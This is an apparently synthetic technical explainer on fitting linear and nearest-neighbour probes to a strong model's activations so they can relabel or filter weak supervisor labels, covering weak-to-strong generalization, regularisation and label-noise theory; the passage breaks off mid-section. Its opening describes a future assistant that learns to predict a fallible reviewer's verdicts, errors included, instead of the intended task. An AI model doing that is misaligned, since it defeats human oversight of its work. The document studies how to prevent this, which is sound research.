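# Linear and nearest-neighbour probes on a strong model's activations as a source of training labels

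## Weak labels, frozen activations and the two kinds of probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input, without changing the network. Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information a network carries, but a probe also makes a prediction for every input, and a developer can use those predictions as training labels. This is attractive when some of the available labels are wrong and the network being trained is more capable than whoever supplied them.

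Developers usually take a model pretrained on a large body of text or images and fine-tune it, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The labels come from people or other models, and both make mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, yet the reviewer's verdicts would be the training labels. The assistant might learn the intended task, or it might learn to predict the reviewer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Training on those verdicts does not favour the intended task, because a perfect copy of the reviewer fits the labels best.

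The *weak supervisor* is the person or smaller model that supplies fallible labels, called *weak labels*. A *trusted label* is correct, or at least a reliable labeller has checked it. The *strong model* is the more capable pretrained model that the developer wants to train.

### Imitating the problem with a small model

To study the problem on existing models, Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the fallible person. They split a labelled dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model on the trusted labels of one half. This model, the weak supervisor, then predicted labels for the other half. These weak labels are often *soft*, meaning they are probabilities such as 0.8 instead of a plain yes. Next, the team fine-tuned the strong model on the weak labels, a step called weak-to-strong fine-tuning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on trusted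 labels. That copy's score is the *strong ceiling*, a rough measure of what the strong model can do on the task with sound supervision.

The split matters because a model's predictions on its own training examples would be unrealistically accurate. For the same reason, Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as several that share a question, in the same half. The interpretability team at the research group EleutherAI, whose probe experiments are discussed below, divided its data into four parts: one for training the weak supervisor, one for training the strong model, a validation set for deciding when to stop training, and a test set. The validation set has weak labels because trusted labels would give the experimenter information that is missing in the situation under study. Only the test set, which no model trains on, has trusted labels for scoring.

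Using small models in place of human supervisors probably makes the results look better than they should. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will likely be very good at predicting human judgements, including the errors, because they will have learned from human text. The strong models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models' errors, so they were less prone to copy their supervisors than future models may be to copy people.

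### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure in this setup is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}
$$

Each term is a score on the test set, and the student is either the strong model or a probe, trained on the weak labels. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 0.70, the strong ceiling is 0.90 and the student scores 0.82. The student gained 0.12 of a possible 0.20, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that copies the weak supervisor perfectly gets 0, and one that matches the strong ceiling gets 1. Theoretical papers tend to use errors instead of scores. For example, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the student's reduction in excess risk (expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum) by the strong ceiling's reduction, which is the same ratio with the subtractions reversed.

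Burns and colleagues scored their language tasks by accuracy, while EleutherAI used ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly drawn positive example higher than a randomly drawn negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. *ROC Curves and AUC* notes that the measure depends only on the order of the scores.

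PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but nothing in the formula keeps it there, and it becomes erratic when the weak supervisor is already close to the ceiling. Take a weak supervisor at 0.93, a strong ceiling of 0.95 and a probe at 0.90:

$$
\text{PGR} = \frac{0.90 - 0.93}{0.95 - 0.93} = \frac{-0.03}{0.02} = -1.5
$$

The probe scores 0.03 lower than the labels it learned from, which is disappointing but not a severe failure. With a weak supervisor at 0.70 and a ceiling of 0.90, the same shortfall would give a PGR of −0.15. The small gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling in the first example also magnifies measurement error. If a second training run put that ceiling at 0.94, the PGR would drop from −1.5 to −3 without any change in the probe.

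One such dataset can distort an average. If nine datasets have a PGR of 0.5 and a tenth has −1.5, the mean is 0.3 but the median is still 0.5. Experimenters have dealt with this in different ways. Burns and colleagues reported medians across their language tasks. EleutherAI left out four datasets on which the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999, and still cut some extremely low values off one of its graphs. Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose the two models in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* partly because there was a substantial gap between them. A PGR far below zero is therefore hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it.

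### Activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of typically a few thousand numbers for every token position. These vectors are the model's *activations*. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) writes $h_i^\ell \in \mathbb{R}^D$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, where $D$ is the number of entries. The activations are *frozen* when the experimenter does not change the model's weights, so the same text always produces the same vectors. The experimenter can then compute them once, store them and fit many probes with little extra compute.

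A text of 200 tokens has 200 vectors at a given layer, and a simple probe needs one. Researchers often use the vector at the last token, because in most language models each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last can reflect the whole text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last-token vector, either from a single layer or from all layers joined end to end. The main alternative is the mean over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines a mean-pooled probe that scores every token and averages the scores, which for a linear probe is the same as averaging the vectors first. In EleutherAI's *Attention Probes*, mean probes did better on one collection of datasets and last-token probes on another.

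Researchers also have to choose which layer's activations to use. Burns and colleagues used the final activations, just before the model turns them into output, while EleutherAI used layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

### The linear probe

The usual linear probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation vector $h$ by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into a probability:

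$$
p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}
$$

Geometrically, the vector $w$ picks out one direction in activation space. Inputs that lie far enough along it count as positive, and the rest count as negative. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise a loss over the $N$ training examples, where $\tilde y_i$ is the weak label of example $i$:

$$
-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\tilde y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-\tilde y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_2^2
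$$

The sum is the cross-entropy. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the label is 1, the example contributes about 0.11. If the label is 0, it contributes about 2.3. These values don't depend on whether the label is correct, so a wrong weak label affects the probe's training just as a correct one would. The last term is the L2 penalty, which increases with the size of the weights. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the weights smaller and makes it harder for the probe to fit every label.

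*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tunes $\alpha$ on held-out examples, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses cross-validation to choose the penalty, the layer and the token position together. Both procedures are sound when the held-out labels are good. With only weak labels, they select the probe that best predicts the weak supervisor's labels, which may not be the one that best predicts the true labels.

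### The kNN probe

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) probe has no weights to fit. It stores the activation vectors of the training examples with their labels, and for a new input it finds the $k$ stored vectors at the smallest distance and takes a vote. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, give the definition formally. If $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest stored points to $x$, the share of the vote for class $y$ is

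$$
\eta_k(y; x) = \frac{1}{|N_k(x)|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i = y,\; x_i \in N_k(x)\,\big]
$$

and the prediction is the class with the largest share. Here $x$ stands for the vector that represents an input inside a model. With $k = 50$, EleutherAI's setting, an input whose neighbours include 31 positives gets a score of 0.62 and a positive prediction. When the labels are soft, the probe averages them.

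The number $k$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ in logistic regression, since a vote among more neighbours depends less on any one label. When $k = 1$ and the probe is applied to its own training examples, each example is its own nearest neighbour and keeps its original label.

### Random noise and systematic error

How much a probe can correct depends on the pattern of errors in the weak labels as well as the error rate. Burns and colleagues built artificial weak labels by flipping as many trusted labels as a particular weak model got wrong. In one version they flipped examples at random, which produces random label noise. In another they flipped the examples with the longest prompts, which produces a systematic label error. The two sets have the same accuracy, but the models they trained on them generalised very differently.

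*Random label noise* is independent of the input. Formally, once the true label $y$ is given, the chance of a wrong weak label $\tilde y$ does not depend on anything else about the input $x$:

$$
P(\tilde y \mid x, y) = P(\tilde y \mid y)
$$

The simplest kind of label noise is symmetric noise, in which every label has the same chance of flipping. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes it from class-conditional noise, in which the chance depends on the true class. For example, labellers might call wolves dogs more often than they call cats dogs, but every photograph of a wolf is equally likely to be mislabelled. With *systematic label error*, the chance also depends on the input itself, and similar inputs tend to receive the same wrong label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this instance-dependent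 noise and observes that most existing methods deal with the easier, instance-independent kind.

A kNN probe corrects random label errors much more reliably than errors concentrated on similar inputs. Suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong at random and that an input's 50 neighbours all truly belong to its own class. About ten of those neighbours will have wrong labels, and the chance that a majority do is less than one in a million. Suppose instead that the same 20% of errors all fall on the longest prompts, and that long prompts lie close together in activation space. A long prompt's neighbours are then mostly long prompts with wrong labels, so the majority vote is wrong too. Adding more examples of the same kind would not help.

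Real weak labels look more like the longest-prompt case. A small model's answer is a function of the input, so its errors are too. Human labellers are less regular, but *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses a statistical test to argue that noise in real-world data is unlikely to be independent of the input, even within a class. However, whether a probe can detect a pattern in the errors depends on the strong model, because the probe receives only that model's activations. Errors that follow a feature of the text are effectively random to the probe if the activations barely register that feature.

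### Three uses of a probe

EleutherAI fitted both kinds of probe to the strong model's frozen activations, with the weak labels as targets, and used them in three ways.

The way to use a probe that takes the least compute is to run it on new inputs and take its output as the answer, leaving the strong model's weights unchanged. This method is limited to what a linear boundary or a vote among neighbours can extract from the activations. A property is *linearly readable* if a linear probe trained on trusted labels can predict it well. If a property isn't linearly readable, a linear probe trained on weak labels can't predict it well either.

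In *probe relabelling*, the probe produces a new label for each example it was fitted on, and the strong model then trains on these labels instead of the weak ones. All of the data stays in use, and because fine-tuning changes the strong model's weights, the final model can in principle do better than the probe. It can also learn new errors where the probe replaced a correct weak label with a wrong one.

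*Probe filtering* is more cautious because it changes no labels. It drops the examples on which the probe and the weak label disagree most, which in most of EleutherAI's runs meant the top 10%. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 weak labels are wrong and the filter removes 1,000 examples. Even if every removed label is wrong, 1,000 errors remain among 9,000 examples, so the error rate falls from 20% to 11%. The probe can also disagree with a correct label on an unusual input, and those examples are often worth keeping. Bahri and colleagues mention a variant in which the system flags a suspicious label for an annotator and proposes another based on the example's neighbours.

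All three uses depend on the strong model's representation already separating the true classes better than the weak labels do. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to generate complicated code should also represent whether the code follows its instructions, so the weak supervisor only has to elicit what the model learned in pretraining, not teach it the task. For example, the activations of 2,000 inputs might form two well-separated clusters, one for each true class, with weak labels that are right for 75% of the inputs in each. A classifier trained on these labels that can only give one label to each cluster will label all 2,000 inputs correctly, even though 500 of its training labels were wrong.

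This explanation assumes that the clusters match the property of interest. The activations may separate texts by length, topic or style at least as cleanly, and if a weak supervisor relies on one of those cues, its labels will fit the wrong grouping rather well. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the data are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, and only a prior in favour of the truth can outweigh that evidence. For a probe, that prior has to come from the geometry of the activations, and the penalty or $k$ sets its weight. An experimenter with trusted labels can check whether the true classes are linearly readable, but a good result would show only that a suitable direction exists. Fitting a probe to weak labels might still produce a different one.

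## How regularisation turns a probe towards salient directions

The L2 penalty depends only on the size of a probe's weights. A probe's output can follow a direction with a small weight if activations vary a lot along it, but needs a large weight for the same effect if they barely vary. A stronger penalty therefore turns a probe towards *salient directions*, the ones along which activations vary a lot across the data. EleutherAI describes a larger $k$ in a kNN probe in the same terms, as a bias towards whatever is salient in the activations, although the mechanism is different.

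### How much of each direction survives

Ridge regression shows the effect exactly. It fits a linear probe by squared error instead of cross-entropy and adds the same L2 penalty, whose strength statisticians usually call $\lambda$. Subtract the means from the activations and the labels, and describe each activation vector by its coordinates along the principal components, a set of perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. Each coordinate's weight then has its own separate minimisation problem. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one coordinate, $c$ its covariance with the weak label and $w$ its weight. The part of the loss that depends on $w$ is

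$$
-2cw + s^2w^2 + \lambda w^2
$$

The first two terms come from the squared error and the third from the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$
w = \frac{c}{s^2+\lambda} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\lambda}\cdot\frac{c}{s^2}
$$

For a direction with variance $s^2$, the penalty reduces the weight from $c/s^2$ to $c/(s^2+\lambda)$, so the direction keeps the fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ of its unregularised contribution. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99%, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. Hastie derives the same pattern in *Ridge Regularization* (2020): "the smaller the PC, the more the shrinkage".

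Without a penalty, a probe can point in a low-variance direction. Its weight $c/s^2$ can be large even when the covariance $c$ is tiny, if the variance $s^2$ is much smaller. With $c = 0.001$ and $s^2 = 0.0001$ the weight is 10, and a penalty of only 0.01 cuts it to about 0.1. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that unregularised regression probes pointed in low-variance directions in both a toy transformer and Meta's Llama-2-7B. These probes predicted their targets well, but changing the activations along those directions had no effect on the model's behaviour. Ridge probes pointed in high-variance directions, and changing the activations along those did affect behaviour, though the experimenters had chosen the penalty for that effect.

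A strong penalty favours salient directions that correlate at least somewhat with the weak labels. If a direction has no covariance with those labels, $c$ is zero and so is the weight, however high the direction's variance and whatever the penalty.

### Logistic regression at both extremes

Logistic regression has no such formula, but its behaviour under a very strong penalty is simple. The weights are then close to zero, and the probe gives almost every input the same probability, $\bar p$, which is the average weak label. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero, with $\alpha$ as the penalty's strength, gives

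$$
2\alpha w \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\tilde y_i-\bar p)\,h_i = \bar p(1-\bar p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)
$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean activations of the inputs with positive and negative weak labels. The probe points from one class mean to the other, and $\alpha$ affects only the length of $w$. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a version of this limit for a broad family of smooth convex losses that includes the logistic loss. Ridge regression has the same limit, since $c/(s^2+\lambda)$ is nearly proportional to $c$ once $\lambda$ is much larger than every variance.

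If labellers randomly flip 20% of the labels in each of two equally large classes, the class means move towards each other along the line that joins them, so the difference of means shrinks to 60% of its length but keeps its direction. With finite data the noise still adds sampling error, but it does not bias the probe towards any particular direction. Logistic regression without a penalty does not have this guarantee. Van Rooyen and colleagues took a dataset that earlier theorists had built to exploit this weakness and tested the hinge loss, another common convex loss, with a negligible penalty. When they flipped 40% of the labels, the hinge classifier misclassified 42% of test examples on average, while the difference-of-means classifier misclassified none. However, the difference of means can be less accurate because it ignores low-variance directions. On one real dataset with no added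 noise, its error was 0.19, against 0.05 for the hinge loss.

With little or no regularisation, a probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand training examples can often fit every label, including the wrong ones. Hastie points out that unpenalised logistic regression then has no finite solution, because larger weights always reduce the cross-entropy a little further. A very small penalty keeps the weights finite but still lets the probe fit every label. If a wrongly labelled input resembles correctly labelled ones along all the salient directions, the probe can only fit its label using low-variance directions.

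Probes between the extremes may have little in common except their predictions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a family of directions that runs from Fisher's discriminant, which corrects the difference of means for the spread within each class, to the plain difference of means. The two ends can be almost perpendicular. In experiments on how models handle conflicting instructions, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that logistic and difference-of-means probes both separated the classes cleanly, yet the average cosine between their directions was 0.069 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) left logistic probes out of its main analysis because the features such a probe relies on are not well defined until someone sets the penalty.

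Regularisation often changes a probe's accuracy less than its direction. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty of a hallucination probe by a factor of 10,000, and the AUC changed by at most 0.8%. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted probes to easy questions with correct labels and tested them on hard questions that the models had learned to answer wrongly. Logistic regression and the difference of means had similar average PGRs (0.68 and 0.69), but logistic regression did much better on one inference task (0.83 against 0.65) and much worse on subtraction (0.51 against 0.68).

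The choice of probe can matter more when the test inputs differ from the training inputs. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical questions. On telegraphic clinical notes, the difference of means beat penalised logistic regression by 0.07 AUC on average. The paper suggests that the L2 penalty tied the logistic probe too closely to the textbook data. Too weak a penalty seems the likelier cause, since a stronger one would have brought the logistic probe closer to the difference of means. All of these probes learned from labels that the experimenters took to be correct, so they had few errors to fit.

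### An example with a heuristic

With weak labels, the penalty can decide whether a probe is more or less accurate than its supervisor. Suppose that each input has two independent properties, truth $T$ and an irrelevant heuristic $Q$, both following a standard Gaussian distribution. The true label is positive when $T$ is above zero. A weak supervisor gives the two properties equal weight, so its score is $T+Q$ and its label is positive when that sum is above zero. A rule that scores inputs by $aT+bQ$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, is right with probability

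$$
1-\frac{\arctan(b/a)}{180^\circ}
$$

For the weak supervisor, $b/a = 1$, the angle is 45° and the accuracy is 75%. All of its errors are systematic.

Suppose the strong model's activations have two coordinates, $4T$ with variance 16 and $Q$ with variance 1. Without a penalty, a ridge probe trained on the weak scores reproduces $T+Q$ exactly, so its accuracy is also 75%. With $\lambda = 4$, the penalty shrinks the truth term to $16/20 = 0.8$ of its original size and the heuristic term to $1/5 = 0.2$. The probe then outputs $0.8T + 0.2Q$, a ratio of 4 to 1, and its accuracy is 92%. As the penalty grows without limit, the ratio approaches that of the variances, 16 to 1, and the accuracy reaches 98%. Training on yes-or-no weak labels instead of scores gives the same ratios.

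If the heuristic has variance 16 and truth has variance 1, the same penalties turn the probe towards the heuristic instead. The table shows both cases and how often the probe agrees with the weak labels.

| Penalty | Accuracy if truth is salient | Accuracy if the heuristic is salient | Agreement with weak labels, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| $\lambda = 4$ | 92% | 58% | 83% |
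| Unlimited | 98% | 52% | 77% |

A linear probe can read truth perfectly in both cases, so a strong model trained on trusted labels could score 100%. Using that score as the ceiling, a penalty of 4 gives a PGR of 0.69 when truth is salient and −0.69 when the heuristic is salient. The experiments discussed below in which a competing feature is more salient than the truth resemble the second case.

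Salience also depends on how the experimenter scales the activations. Many researchers divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses a penalty of 10 on activations scaled to unit variance. In the example, this scaling would give $T$ and $Q$ the same variance, and every penalty would leave the accuracy at 75%. Scaling has a less drastic effect on real activations, because their coordinates are correlated and some combinations of them still vary more than others. But the same penalty of 10 would regularise scaled and raw activations by different amounts.

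### The penalty as a prior

Ridge regression has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose that before seeing any labels, one expects each weight to come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and that each label equals a linear function of the activations plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable weights are then the ridge solution with

$$
\lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{N\tau^2}
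$$

when the loss averages the squared errors over $N$ examples. Hastie gives the formula for summed errors, which has no $N$.

This prior gives the weights in all directions the same variance, so directions in which the activations vary more have larger expected effects on the output. A weight with variance $\tau^2$ on a coordinate with variance $s^2$ contributes $\tau^2s^2$ to the expected variance of the output. Under this prior, the first coordinate in the example is therefore expected to explain sixteen times as much of the labels' variation as the second, whichever property it carries, so the prior favours the truth only if the truth is salient.

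In the formula, the best penalty increases with the noise and decreases with the number of examples. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that this penalty minimises the average error under the same assumptions. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses the same optimum in one of the theorems that the next section covers. However, a weak supervisor's heuristic does not count as noise here. In the example, the weak score is an exact linear function of the activations, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the formula gives a penalty of zero. Collecting more weak labels wouldn't help, since it would only show more clearly that the labels depend on $Q$.

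Early stopping has much the same effect as a penalty. If training starts from zero weights and proceeds by very small steps of gradient descent, Ali and colleagues show that after time $t$ a direction has reached the fraction

$$
1-e^{-ts^2}
$$

of its unregularised contribution. Salient directions arrive first. Setting $t = 1/\lambda$ gives roughly the same behaviour as ridge regression. In the example with salient truth, stopping at $t = 1/4$ gives truth 98% of its contribution and the heuristic 22%, for an accuracy of 93%, against 92% for the matching penalty. Ali and colleagues also prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of the matching ridge solution. These results are for linear regression on fixed activations. Fine-tuning a whole network changes the activations as it goes, so they apply to it only as an analogy.

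### Distances and neighbourhoods

Variance affects a kNN probe because the probe picks neighbours by distance. The squared distance between two activation vectors is the sum of their squared differences along each direction. For two randomly chosen inputs, a direction with variance $s^2$ adds $2s^2$ to this sum on average. In the example with salient truth, $T$ accounts for 16/17 (94%) of the average squared distance.

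Suppose an input's $k$ nearest neighbours all lie within a distance of 2. They differ from it by at most half a standard deviation in truth, but by up to two in the heuristic. Averaging their weak labels therefore preserves most of the information about truth and blurs the heuristic. If $k$ is very small and the data are dense, the neighbours are nearly identical to the input in both respects, and the vote reproduces the supervisor's judgement. If the variances were swapped, a larger neighbourhood would blur truth instead.

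Real activations have thousands of low-variance directions, which together can make up most of the distance between two inputs but have less effect on which inputs are closest. If 4,000 independent directions have a variance of 0.01 each, they add 80, give or take about 2, to nearly every squared distance. The squared difference along a single direction with variance 16 ranges from zero to over 100, so that direction still largely determines which inputs are closest.

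Raising $k$ eventually destroys useful information too. Suppose 300 of 10,000 training inputs are positive and form an isolated cluster. With $k = 50$, all of a positive input's neighbours are in the cluster and the vote is correct. Once $k$ passes 600, most of its neighbours come from outside the cluster, so every positive input is classified as negative. At $k = 10{,}000$, every input has the same neighbours and the same score of 0.03, so the probe always predicts the majority class and its AUC is 0.5. By contrast, a linear probe keeps a direction that can rank the inputs even as its L2 penalty grows without limit.

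### Choosing the strength

*RAPTOR* (2026) introduces a logistic probe with a tuned ridge penalty and reports that the behaviour of such probes depends heavily on regularisation. Experimenters usually choose the penalty whose probe best predicts held-out labels, using either a separate validation set or cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn.

Tuning a probe on noisy held-out labels works reasonably well when the noise is random. If a labeller flips labels with probability $\rho$, a probe with true accuracy $A$ agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of $\rho + (1-2\rho)A$. With 20% noise, a probe that is 90% accurate scores 74% and one that is 80% accurate scores 68%, so the better probe still scores higher. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) defends using small noisy validation sets for tuning and early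 stopping, because held-out accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the noisy distribution. Cross-validation also adapts to the amount of noise. In experiments with ensembles of decision trees, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that cross-validation selected fewer trees as the share of flipped labels increased.

When the weak labels have systematic errors, higher agreement with them need not mean higher accuracy. In the worked example, agreement is highest without a penalty, so cross-validation would select no penalty and the probe would copy its supervisor. No selection rule based only on the activations and weak labels can determine whether a strong penalty will raise accuracy to 98% or lower it to 52%, because the activations and labels have exactly the same joint distribution whether the salient coordinate carries the truth or the heuristic.

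Selecting a model on noisy labels can also reduce accuracy in practice. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) used a noisy oracle to pick the best model from each of 18 collections. The chosen model was always less accurate than the best one, by between 0.96% and 15.93%. Tuning on noisy labels may still be better than not tuning. *crowd-hpo* (2025) found that selection criteria designed for noisy crowd labels improved strongly on default settings. However, crowds have an advantage over a single weak supervisor, because disagreements between annotators expose some of their errors.

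Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, instead used trusted labels to choose the penalty. The probes were trained on five open models that read Python functions before and after a security fix, and the fix shows which version was vulnerable. Wiryadi tried three values of $C$, the inverse of the penalty's strength, with five-fold cross-validation. All code from one project went in the same fold, so that a probe could not gain by recognising a codebase. This selected $C = 0.01$ for all five models, the strongest penalty tried, and an even stronger one might have done better. On 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data, the probes scored the vulnerable function higher than its fixed version in 61% to 67% of cases.

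A developer who has only weak labels for most of the data may still be able to get enough trusted labels to choose the penalty, because choosing among a few penalties takes far fewer labels than fitting thousands of weights. In the worked example, 100 trusted labels would almost certainly distinguish a probe with 92% accuracy from one with 58%. Labels of intermediate quality can also work if their errors are rare. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tuned its penalty on sentences that a program had scrambled and labelled ungrammatical. A language model confirmed that label for about 94% of a sample. The resulting probes outperformed the probed models' sentence probabilities on human-curated grammaticality benchmarks.

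Without any trusted labels, a developer can only fix the regularisation strength in advance, as Mallen and colleagues did with a penalty of 0.001, or use the difference of means, which has no strength to set. Either choice assumes something about how salient the truth is. EleutherAI used an L2 penalty of 0.01 alongside $k = 50$. It also swept over other values, covered below, but scored those probes against trusted labels. The sweeps therefore show how well each setting could do, not which one a developer with only weak labels would have picked.

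## When a linear model provably outperforms its noisy teacher

The probe in the last example beat its supervisor because truth was more salient than the heuristic. Theorists have proved similar results for much broader classes of data and identified several conditions under which the advantage disappears. They usually call the weak supervisor the teacher. Their set-up is that of Burns and colleagues, except that the teacher's own training labels sometimes contain random noise and the student is a linear model on the strong model's fixed features. This describes a linear probe exactly, but it describes fine-tuning only if the strong model's features barely change during training.

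### Which errors the student inherits

A supervisor's error affects the student on new inputs only if the strong model's main features can express that error. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a formula for ridge regression. They divide each model's features into a principal part, whose statistics they can estimate reliably from a training sample, and a remainder with little variance in any one direction. When they apply the theory to real models, they use the most salient directions as the principal part.

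Let $y$ be the vector of true labels for the student's $n$ training inputs. For large samples, the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and those of the strong ceiling is close to

$$
\Big\lVert P_s\,(I-P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt{n}}\Big\rVert^2
$$

$P_w$ keeps the part of the labels that the supervisor can express with its principal features, so $(I-P_w)\,y$ is roughly the supervisor's error. $P_s$ keeps the part of that error that the strong model can express with its own principal features. Along a direction with variance $s^2$, $P_s$ multiplies the error by $s^2/(s^2+\beta+\gamma)$. This is the shrinkage factor of ridge regression, where the total penalty is the student's penalty $\beta$ plus an implicit penalty $\gamma$ from the remaining low-variance features.

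Xue and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small example. The true label $y$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The supervisor has one principal feature, $\sqrt{0.6}\,y+\sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable. Its best prediction is $0.6y+0.49\zeta$, with a mean squared error of 0.4. The strong model's principal feature is $y$ itself, and none of its features contains $\zeta$. The student therefore learns only the $0.6y$ part, so its error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The strong ceiling's error is close to zero, which makes the PGR 0.6. If the task were to predict whether $y$ is positive, the supervisor would be right 78% of the time and the student almost always.

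The student in this example reproduces the weak labels on its training inputs almost perfectly, including the errors. Each training input has its own pattern of low-variance noise, nearly perpendicular to every other input's pattern, so the student can use that pattern to fit the input's label error with almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. We can't assume it will happen with a probe on real activations, because the example requires the number of directions to be far larger than the square of the number of training inputs. For 1,000 inputs that means well over a million directions, and an activation vector has only a few thousand entries.

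Suppose that the strong model also has a feature for $\zeta$, as salient as the one for $y$. The student can then express the supervisor's whole prediction, and its error rises from 0.16 to 0.4. A richer representation can therefore make a student worse if it adds the feature that causes the supervisor's mistakes. The supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from accuracy alone how much of the gap a student will recover.

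### Labels that are nearly random

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that, in yes-or-no classification, a student can learn well from labels that individually carry almost no information. The features are Gaussian, with a few salient directions and very many others, and the true label is the sign of one salient coordinate. The teacher has a subset of the student's features, and its salient directions stand out less. Both models use *minimum-norm interpolation*, which picks the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly. This is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty shrinks to zero.

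The supervisor trains on $n$ trusted labels and then labels $n^u$ new inputs. Everything else also scales with $n$. The strong model has $n^p$ features, of which $n^r$ are salient, and the salient ones carry a share $n^{-q}$ of the total variance. The exponents $p_w$, $q_w$ and $r_w$ describe the supervisor in the same way. For a range of exponents, the supervisor's accuracy tends to 50% as $n$ grows, while the student's tends to 100% if

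$$
u > q_w + r_w - \min\{\,1-r,\; p+1-2(q+r)\,\}
$$

With fewer weak labels than this, the student's accuracy also tends to 50%. For example, if the strong model has $p = 2$, $q = 0.65$ and $r = 0.6$, and the supervisor has $p_w = 1.8$, $q_w = 0.9$ and $r_w = 0.6$, the student needs more than about $n^{1.1}$ weak labels. Using the supervisor's numerical scores instead of its yes-or-no answers would change only constant factors.

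In the proof, the student's score on a new input is $a x_* + b g$, where $x_*$ is the coordinate that determines the true label and $g$ is independent noise. This has the same form as the score $aT+bQ$ in the earlier example, so accuracy depends on the ratio of $a$ to $b$ in the same way. The supervisor's weight vector has a very small positive component along the true coordinate, and the rest is spread over a huge number of other directions. Because the true coordinate is more salient in the strong model's features, the shortest weight vector uses it more. As the number of weak labels increases, $a$ grows faster than $b$.

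The strong model in this theorem has every feature the supervisor has, so it could copy the supervisor exactly. Wu and Sahai expect it to do so once there are many more weak labels than features, because the labels then nearly determine the weights and the best fit is the supervisor's own rule. A lightly regularised probe with 4,000 weights and 100,000 weak labels is in this situation. The theorem also doesn't show that a model can improve itself from near-random to near-perfect, because no exponents satisfy its conditions when the supervisor and the student have the same features.

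The jump from 50% to 100% depends on the true direction being one of the principal components. Wu and Sahai concede that this is rare in practice, and they expect accuracy to move between two intermediate levels instead. In their simulations with $n = 50$, the student's accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels. The supervisor may also rely heavily on a direction that is moderately salient in the strong model. In that case, they expect a student with enough weak labels to learn that direction and imitate the supervisor.

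### Correcting the supervisor's regularisation

A student can also improve on a supervisor that has the same features but a badly chosen penalty. Moniri and Hassani study this case with ridge regression on Gaussian features with equal variance. The true label is linear in the features, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $d$ features and $n_t$ training labels, the supervisor's best penalty is $\sigma^2 d/n_t$ by the Bayesian formula.

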